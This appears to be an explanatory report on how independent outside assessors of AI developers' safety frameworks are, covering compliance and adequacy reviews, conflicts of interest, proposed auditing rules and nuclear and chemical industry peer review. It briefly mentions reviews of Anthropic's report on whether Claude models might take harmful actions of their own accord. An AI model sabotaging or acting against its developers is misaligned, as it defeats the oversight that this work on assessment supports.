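# The independence of outside assessors of AI developers' safety frameworks

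## Safety frameworks and who checks them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) states which severe risks it tests for, which test results would call for action, and what it will then do. These are mostly catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Legislators have since built on these documents. The resulting laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the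 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

A safety framework is a company's promise about its own conduct. Customers, governments and rival developers can read the promise, but the test results, internal messages and release decisions stay inside the company, and even the board may see only part of them. Outside assessors exist to check the promise against this internal evidence. Their findings are worth little to the public if the developer can influence what they conclude, and the developer usually picks the assessor and decides what it may see.

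### What a framework commits a developer to

An invented commitment, simpler than any real one, might read, "Before release, we will test whether the model gives serious help with biological weapons. If it does, we will put named safeguards in place before releasing it." It has a risk, a test, a threshold ("serious help"), a consequence and a deadline.

Real commitments are longer and give developers more discretion. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was close to the invented rule. It allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a set threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The current edition, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. A model reaches its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such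 as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic effect. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain protections including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. It may change the specifics as long as the protections remain at least as robust.

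The policy an assessor checks against also changes. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It now commits to delay only in particular cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it may pause but has not promised to. An assessor can therefore hold Anthropic to less than before on pausing, but to more on publishing its reasoning, because the company must now issue regular Risk Reports explaining why it considers the risks of its models acceptable. Anthropic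 amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so anyone checking its conduct over the year must establish which version applied on each date.

### Evaluation, compliance review and adequacy review

In an evaluation, an outsider gives the model tasks and measures what it can do. In a compliance review, the outsider checks whether the developer did what its framework requires. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, would keep the risk acceptably low.

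These reviews can reach different conclusions about the same developer. Suppose a developer tests its new model a week before release with a quiz of textbook biology questions, gets a low score, and releases the model without special safeguards. Under the invented commitment, a compliance reviewer has to pass this developer, because it ran the test before release and the result didn't trigger any further requirements. An adequacy reviewer should fail the framework, because a quiz is weak evidence of whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work, and because "serious help" is so vague that the developer never had to use a better test. An evaluator who gives the same model harder tasks may well find it dangerous.

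Suppose another developer has biologists design a demanding test, defines the threshold precisely and specifies strong safeguards. Its model crosses the threshold, but the engineers are under deadline pressure and don't switch the safeguards on until four days after release. The framework is good, but the developer has broken it. A developer that forgets to run a required test has also broken its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless and an evaluator would find nothing wrong with it.

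Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy includes cases of both sorts. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay was a clear breach but had almost no bearing on danger. Weak elicitation is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model look safe, and a reviewer who checked only that the tests had taken place could miss it entirely. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing itself. It dealt with the late evaluations partly by lengthening the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes testing worse. That may be right, but the change also means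 that a developer can return to compliance by loosening the rule, and only an adequacy reviewer would have standing to object.

### Who could do a compliance review

The 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues, led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest treatment of compliance reviews. It covers voluntary reviews that a developer commissions, but not whether the safety frameworks themselves are adequate. Its case for such reviews rests largely on research from other fields showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

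They consider six kinds of reviewer and rate each on five criteria:

| Kind of reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management expertise | Compliance review expertise | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms (e.g. METR, Apollo Research) | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
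| Consulting firms (e.g. McKinsey, Accenture) | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms (e.g. BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms (e.g. NCC Group, Mandiant) | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms (e.g. Latham & Watkins, Freshfields) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and each comes with a line or two of reasons. The accounting firms rate higher on everything except knowledge of AI, where the evaluation firms are strong. The authors therefore favour combining them, for instance with an accounting firm in charge and an evaluation firm as subcontractor.

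The paper then describes three levels of ambition. In the minimalist version, a Big Four accounting firm reads high-level material (organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from management) and grades the developer only against the text of its framework. The developer announces that a review took place, but does not hold any release for the result or set a date for the next review. For the invented commitment, such a reviewer might read a manager's signed statement that the biological weapons test happened, but would never see the results.

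In the more ambitious version, an evaluation firm joins the review. The reviewers also read internal reports, interview staff and check a short list of controls, which are concrete items that can be marked done or not done. For the invented commitment, one control might be that a named manager signed the test report before the release date. The developer publishes the overall result, sends a summary to governments, large customers and industry bodies, holds back certain actions until it complies in a few key areas, and repeats the review every year. The comprehensive version adds specialists in the relevant fields, a longer list of controls, a public summary report and access to technical material such as evaluation results and system logs. Only in this version could a reviewer compare the biological weapons results with what management had signed.

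Even at this level, the developer keeps a good deal of discretion. It chooses the reviewer, may exempt sources it considers too sensitive or costly, and may decide where it has fallen short by selecting the findings it agrees with.

Independence is not among the five criteria. Homewood and colleagues discuss conflicts of interest mainly under the risk of "false results", where a reviewer declares a developer compliant when it is not. They note that reviewers want to keep large clients and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its revenue. A reviewer that also sells the developer consulting or model evaluations has another reason to be lenient. They cite the reviewer's interest in its own reputation as a counterweight, and advise developers to choose a reviewer that provides no other paid services.

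That advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The authors rely mainly on evaluation firms for AI expertise, and those firms evaluate models for developers. The authors count the firms' existing relationships with developers as an advantage, because they have probably already worked out security and cost. Mandiant, one of their examples of a security audit firm, belongs to Google, which is itself a developer. At least one of the authors is affiliated with METR, one of their examples of an evaluation firm.

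Leaving independence out of the ratings is defensible because independence, unlike knowledge of AI, depends on the particular reviewer and developer rather than the kind of firm. An accounting firm may have no ties to one developer and a lucrative consulting contract with another. But this means someone has to examine each pairing of reviewer and developer, and in a voluntary review the developer does that itself.

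### What developers have promised and what has happened

In 2025 Homewood and colleagues could name two companies, Anthropic and G42 (a technology company from Abu Dhabi), that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

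Anthropic's current policy contains two separate commitments. Under the one on compliance, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, if a developer had committed to running a test before a release, this reviewer would check whether the test came before the release but would not be asked to judge whether the test was any good.

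The other commitment, which covers Risk Reports, is closer to adequate. Outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and comment publicly on whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers with relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, must approve the choice.

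Anthropic is firmly committed to much less than this description suggests. It says that it will "work toward" comprehensive review and calls the practice an experiment. It must obtain a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information essential to judging the risk. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions hold. The trust can also request a review at any time, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The reviewer has no veto, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

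Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did most of the known reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, examines Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own accord that would contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

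The most instructive review is METR (2026), from May, which examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe arising from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. A reader who looked only at the verdict would miss that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low.

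SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, covers biological weapons, the subject of the invented commitment. It published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and in October 2026 was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR also assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It now has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic.

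All of these reviewers judged risks, or the developer's argument about them. Anthropic has been committed to a yearly procedural compliance review since at least 2025, but no results appear to be public. The public still depends largely on the company's own reports to know whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic also chose these reviewers, using criteria it wrote, so its selection is a poor reason to trust METR or SecureBio. Assessors cannot credibly certify their own independence either, so a third party has to vouch for them.

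Staff of other AI companies could assess a developer's safety framework through a consortium that those companies fund and govern, and which would organise the work. Outsiders would rely on the assessors' technical knowledge and on their interest in catching a careless competitor before it harms all the companies.

An accrediting authority, independent of the developers, could examine would-be assessors and approve those it finds competent and impartial. Outsiders would then rely on the authority's standards and its willingness to withdraw approval, even if the developer still chooses and pays the assessor.

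## What it means for an assessor to be independent

Companies pay outside auditors to check their financial accounts, and investors who never see the books rely on the result. Accountants have therefore written detailed rules on independence, and their ethics codes distinguish two kinds. An auditor is independent in fact if no improper influence affects its judgement. It is independent in appearance if it has no ties that would lead a reasonable, informed observer to doubt its judgement.

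An assessor can be unbiased without appearing so, or appear unbiased without being so. A researcher who owns shares in a developer might grade its safety framework honestly, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the grade. Another researcher with no visible ties might soften a report because she hopes the developer will hire her. Outsiders can't observe an assessor's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly deal with visible ties.

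The appearance of independence matters especially for safety frameworks because a lenient assessor may never be found out. An accounting fraud often comes to light when the company runs out of money. But a careless assessor of AI models could pass ten in a row, and if none of them happened to cause a catastrophe, its record would look as good as a careful assessor's.

### Five threats

The international ethics code for accountants lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A threat is a circumstance that could distort an auditor's judgement, whether or not it has done so. Under the code, accountants must identify each threat, assess how serious it is, and then remove the cause, add a safeguard or turn down the work.

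Self-interest arises when an assessor stands to gain or lose by what it finds. Shares are the clearest case, and many experts on the most capable AI systems hold equity in the companies that build them, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Access can matter as much as money, because an organisation that studies unreleased models needs developers to keep sharing them. Brundage and colleagues don't think it is enough to make an assessor's fee independent of the result, because the assessor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings.

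Self-review means judging one's own work. SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, helped G42 write its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at SaferAI, then scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and ranked G42's third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's and ahead of Google DeepMind's. They disclose the connection and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them. But a framework that SaferAI helped to write probably contains much of what SaferAI looks for, so the ranking could make G42's framework look better than it is even if the researchers scored every framework honestly.

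The advocacy threat arises when an assessor promotes a client's position. For example, an evaluation firm might tell legislators that one developer's framework should be the model for a new law, and a year later review whether that developer follows the framework. A bad result would embarrass the firm as well as the developer.

Familiarity makes an assessor too sympathetic, or too ready to accept what it hears. Embedded assessors, such as METR's team with employee-like access at Anthropic, face this threat more than most. After months of working beside a developer's safety staff, an assessor may accept explanations that it would have challenged from a stranger. But working this closely also lets the assessor see things that a visitor would miss.

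Intimidation is real or perceived pressure on an assessor. A manager at the developer might mention informally that a harsh report would make it hard to justify sharing the next model with the assessor. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an assessor that specialises in them can't easily replace a lost client.

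### Six questions for any assessor

Threats to an assessor's independence are hard to measure from outside. The following questions are easier to settle because each has a yes or no answer that a developer or assessor could publish. A "yes" counts in favour of independence.

1. Does someone other than the developer select the assessor?
2. Does someone other than the developer pay the assessor?
3. Does the assessor set the scope and the method?
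4. Can the assessor see what it needs without the developer's consent?
5. Can the assessor publish its findings without the developer's consent?
6. Is the assessor safe from dismissal by the developer?

How much each answer matters depends on the others. A right to publish means little if the developer can dismiss the assessor before the report is finished, or if the contract keeps the assessor from seeing the important evidence. A "yes" can also be weaker than it looks. Approval by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, doesn't make the answer about selection a "yes", because the trust is part of Anthropic.

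Outsiders often can't answer the questions. Developers usually give assessors non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments, and some don't disclose who the assessor was.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, it asked companies about their relationship with each external evaluator, including financial ties, governance ties and whether the evaluator depended on the company commercially. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and the institute can't verify their answers.

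### The rules that assessors have proposed

*Frontier AI Auditing* turns several of these concerns into rules. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, ran policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper uses "auditor" for an outside party that checks a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information.

The paper says individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. But so many experts hold equity that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. The paper therefore applies the ban above all to lead auditors, who should also disclose indirect conflicts. Other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. The paper leaves some cases open, such as an auditor whose index fund includes an AI company, or a former employee who can't quickly sell shares in a private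 one.

Audit firms should avoid depending on any single client for a material part of their revenue, though the paper doesn't settle on a limit for AI. Firms should also keep auditing strictly separate from other services, such as consulting. Otherwise, a firm that has designed a developer's safety tests would have to judge its own design.

The paper also calls for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and audit organisations, in either direction. But if a long wait would shut out too many experts, a recent employee could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, as long as someone else leads it.

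These exceptions are reasonable in a small field, but they apply to the people whose technical judgement may matter most. If a lead auditor with no ties to the developer relies on a former employee to say whether a biological weapons test was hard enough, the former employee has in effect decided the most important question in the review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, but reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, and cite research indicating that a similar requirement improved financial audits. Having to sign gives lead auditors a reason to check a subcontractor's work, but they may still lack the knowledge to do so.

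Much of this also appears in *AEF-1 minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations* (AEF-1), a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Brundage and colleagues say that the independence requirements they borrow from finance and aviation feature prominently in AEF-1. They also cite it for the rules that payment must not depend on the result and that evaluators must be free to choose what they measure, how they draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success or failure. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

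AEF-1 was written partly by people from organisations that it would govern, including staff of METR and AVERI and researchers from SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, hosted the forum's launch, and its announcement of the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from all four organisations. Nearly half of AEF-1's 26 authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that their rules are right.

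This conflict affects some rules more than others. Evaluators and the public both benefit if developers can't dictate methods, so evaluators are well placed to write that rule. They have a larger personal stake in rules on how much they may earn from one developer or how soon they may hire its staff. Established evaluators could also gain from demanding standards that a new competitor would struggle to meet. Someone outside the profession would need to check the rules for both kinds of self-interest.

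AVERI's funding poses a similar question about appearances. The institute raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage describes these donors as people who know what goes on inside the companies and want more accountability. If he is right, their money may push AVERI towards tougher audits. An informed outsider would still want to know which companies the donors work for and whether they own shares in them.

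Disclosure is the easiest remedy for such ties. Canada's AI safety institute includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should disclose, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. But disclosure doesn't remove the tie. A reader who learns that an assessor earns most of its income from one developer has reason to be suspicious, but still can't tell whether the findings are wrong.

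A public authority may yet write its own rules. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators hired by AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Experience in conducting such evaluations was one way to qualify for a place. Evaluators would therefore help to shape the rules they work under here too, although in this case the AI Office is in charge of developing them.

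### Three hard cases

The answers to the six questions are quite different for a grader that works from public documents and takes no money from developers, a developer's internal audit team, and a hired evaluator that can choose its methods but not its scope. The table shows typical answers for each.

| Question | Public-document grader | Internal audit team | Hired evaluator with a fixed scope |
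|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone other than the developer select the assessor? | Yes | No | No |
| Does someone other than the developer pay? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the assessor set scope and method? | Yes | No | Method only |
| Can it see what it needs without consent? | No | No | No |
| Can it publish without consent? | Yes | No | Depends on the contract |
| Is it safe from dismissal by the developer? | Yes | No | No |
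| What does it usually see? | Published documents | Most internal records | What the developer agrees to share |

SaferAI's study shows how much a grader can do with published documents, without needing any developer's agreement. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, and Cohere came last with 8%. They set a deliberately high standard, but they also calculated that a company could reach 51% by matching the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion.

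The method scores each framework as written, without checking whether the developer follows it, so a developer with good internal practices and a vague document scores badly, while one that makes firm promises and breaks them scores well. The paper gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document reporting a model's test results and limits) despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Outsiders could notice that breach because a public document was missing, but they would have no way to notice a skipped internal test. The paper also warns that a developer can earn points for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

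The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader. Its summer 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and the company survey. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator is whether a company completes the survey, so refusing to answer may slightly lower a company's grade. The institute must still assume that official company reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

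Working without developers' permission doesn't make a grader neutral. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A developer could fairly object that this indicator measures agreement with a political position. The two sets of grades also aren't fully separate, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the scoring.

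Assessors that refuse money from developers also have difficulty funding their work. Philanthropy has helped pay for independent assessments but is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press.

An internal audit team is less independent than an outside assessor but has more access to information. Its members are employees who check the rest of the company and can usually report directly to the board. If engineers switched a safeguard on four days late, internal auditors could find the date in the system logs, interview the people responsible and learn whether it had happened before. Outside assessors such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute would probably never learn of the delay.

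An internal audit team can be independent of the engineers whose work it checks, which helps a board that wants to know what its managers are doing. But the developer hires the team's members, pays them and decides whether anyone outside the company reads their reports. Brundage and colleagues conclude that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. An outside assessor could still read the team's reports and ask what management did about them. Many developers don't promise even an internal audit, and seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on it.

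An evaluator hired to work within a fixed scope is the hardest to judge, because its work can be excellent. Suppose a developer hires one to test whether its public chatbot gives serious help with biological weapons. The evaluator designs its own tasks, recruits its own biologists, decides what counts as serious help, and finds little danger. But the contract covers only the public chatbot, and the developer's own staff use a more capable version without the same safeguards. Although the finding is accurate, the developer can still use it to mislead people about how safe its systems are.

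Developers' own guidance tends to favour this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry consortium of AI developers, credits outside assessments with adding "robust methodological independence" but leaves developers to choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. Developers also try to shape assessors' methods. OpenAI has recommended ways to design outside evaluations and hopes its recommendations will inform emerging standards. The advice may be technically sound, since OpenAI knows its models well, but it comes from a company that the evaluators would assess.

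Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change an audit's scope partway through, because important problems may emerge only once the work has begun. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. In the chatbot example, the evaluator would ask to test the internal version as soon as it learned that one existed. If the developer refused without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the evaluator to count the refusal against the developer. The public would benefit only if the contract allowed the evaluator to publish that judgment.

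## How peer review by an industry consortium works

Peer reviewers have the knowledge and the motive to catch a careless competitor, but they may go easy on people who will soon inspect them.

The strongest evidence for peer review comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the companies that run US nuclear plants inspect one another. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without outside checks or real penalties, and its members did no better than other chemical companies. Comparing the two suggests when peers will be strict and how far AI developers could rely on peer review.

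### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The president appointed a commission to investigate, and its work helped persuade the industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. The companies reasoned that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them.

INPO's January 2025 account of its methods appears in a nuclear safety report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses US reactors. Because INPO was describing itself, the account is more reliable on procedures than on results.

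Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies. Most of its budget of about $110 million comes from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. A company therefore can't choose a more lenient inspector or pay more for a better result. But the chief executives who approve the dues also run the companies that INPO inspects. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry reviews INPO's work, but it can only give advice.

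INPO has about 305 permanent employees. Member companies also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months, and these loaned employees make up about a third of its technical staff. For 2025 it expected the industry to provide another 650 people for short assignments such as plant visits. An engineer might spend a week or two examining another company's maintenance and return with ideas for improving her own plant.

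The inspectors measure each plant against standards that INPO writes with its members and that often go beyond federal rules. INPO hosts or leads a visit to each plant about every two years, alternating between full peer reviews and visits that can be much smaller. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who cover everything from fire protection to the quality of the plant's leadership and watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. The basic team for the other visits has four people, only one of them an industry peer, and INPO adjusts its size according to how well the plant has been performing. Between visits, INPO's own staff analyse operating data from every plant for early signs of decline. So although INPO is the standard example of peer review, it depends heavily on permanent professional inspectors.

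After a site visit, INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive. Reporting to the chief executive makes it harder for a plant manager to hide bad news, and it puts the findings before someone who can pay for repairs. The team often adds comments about problems it suspects but can't yet document. INPO expects the company to address every weakness identified, and later checks whether the company has done so.

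If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the company's chief executive and, if necessary, its board of directors. INPO has also had companies explain themselves before its own board, to the heads of other nuclear companies. As a last resort, it can suspend a company's membership. Members can compare much of one another's operating data, but INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private. A company with a poor evaluation is therefore embarrassed mostly in front of a small group of senior executives, whose opinions its chief executive probably cares about most.

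A bad evaluation can also cost a member money. Many of INPO's members belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, and have authorised INPO to send it their evaluation reports. The results affect what they pay for insurance, so INPO doesn't have to fine a badly run plant or persuade competitors to punish it.

The public doesn't see the reports. Members may not distribute them outside their own organisations, and INPO expects them not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly only because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. That is plausible, since a technician who has seen colleagues skip a safety check may not mention it if her words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But the secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether INPO's scores are deserved. By the standards of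 the previous section, INPO has excellent access and almost no freedom to publish.

The government partly makes up for this. The NRC still does its own inspections. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company so that the company can report it. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. NRC staff may also observe some INPO evaluations if the affected members agree. By 2000, when King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* was published, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment of a member to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignores INPO therefore has to consider that the NRC could step in and close the plant.

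Fellow operators can advise a nuclear plant on excellence by themselves, but INPO gives outsiders a majority when its decision counts towards a legal requirement. Federal rules require plants to train their workers properly, and the NRC accepts the industry's approval of training programmes as a way of meeting them. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that five people decide whether to renew each approval, at least three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, and that the NRC reviews the process every year.

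### Whether INPO has made nuclear power safer

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. According to INPO, they now run at a median of more than 93% of their capability, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. Camacho (2026) points out in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. But serious accidents are so rare that even a mediocre inspection system might have gone decades without one. Unplanned shutdowns are more informative because they happen often enough to count. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

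It is still hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US operator is a member, so there are no similar non-member plants to compare. The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, so comparing the years before and after 1979 would mix up the effects of both. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, doesn't try to separate them. It credits the companies' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, the regulator's focus on the largest risks, and INPO.

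Some of INPO's own examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Main generator failures that disrupted power production doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits to examine generators in 2004 and stopped them once performance had improved. Similarly, it reports that mistakes by reactor operators became more common in 2016, then less common after more than 20 visits over the next two years. The visits may well have helped, but INPO starts such programmes when the figures are unusually bad, and unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Companies whose generators keep failing also have strong reasons to fix them without being told.

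INPO has also missed problems, or at least failed to prevent them. In 2003 it began another set of visits after several incidents in which leaks had corroded parts that contain a reactor's pressure. INPO was already evaluating these plants regularly.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, gives INPO much of the credit for today's safety record. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His opinion carries weight because he can compare the two from the inside, but he isn't neutral, because he has defended plans to reduce the NRC's inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely strong. If INPO is strict partly because companies fear the NRC, fewer government inspections could weaken INPO.

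### New companies that hesitate to join

Until recently, INPO could count on everyone joining. But dozens of companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps that year. Three others said they might join, two replied without saying whether they would, and two didn't reply.

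None of the companies told Camacho that it would refuse. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have no operating plants for INPO to inspect. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven further companies outside its supplier programme. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the undecided companies, said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

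The newcomers' hesitation shows how much INPO depends on its members' circumstances. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen INPO's benefits for themselves and are more likely to regard it as red tape. They are also competing to sell new designs, and Place told Gallier that he understood why they wanted to protect their intellectual property. He said INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements just so it could talk to some of them.

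Newcomers may also wonder whether established companies will treat them fairly. Devanney, a blogger critical of INPO, claims that the big utilities control it and don't welcome new competition. This is his own judgement, and INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need. But the worry is reasonable in principle, because a consortium could demand, in the name of safety, procedures that a company with fifty reactors can easily afford and a company with one small reactor can't.

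### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a badly run company's failures also hurt well-run companies.

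The industry's main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes mostly specified activities and let companies choose their own targets. For example, the code on pollution required continual reductions in waste without setting their size. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. The invented commitment gives an AI developer the same kind of freedom by leaving "serious help" undefined.

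Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox wanted to know whether this was enough. Some scholars thought companies would improve even without formal penalties, because they would learn from each other, adopt new values and feel embarrassed about lagging behind. Others expected two problems. Bad performers might join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and companies might adopt the programme on paper while avoiding the expensive work (a form of moral hazard).

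One study covered 3,606 US chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities. The data came from a federal inventory in which factories must report how much of each toxic chemical they release.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each one using the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much pollution to expect each year from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its facilities, with larger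 ones counting for more. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than expected for their size and line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. However, that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

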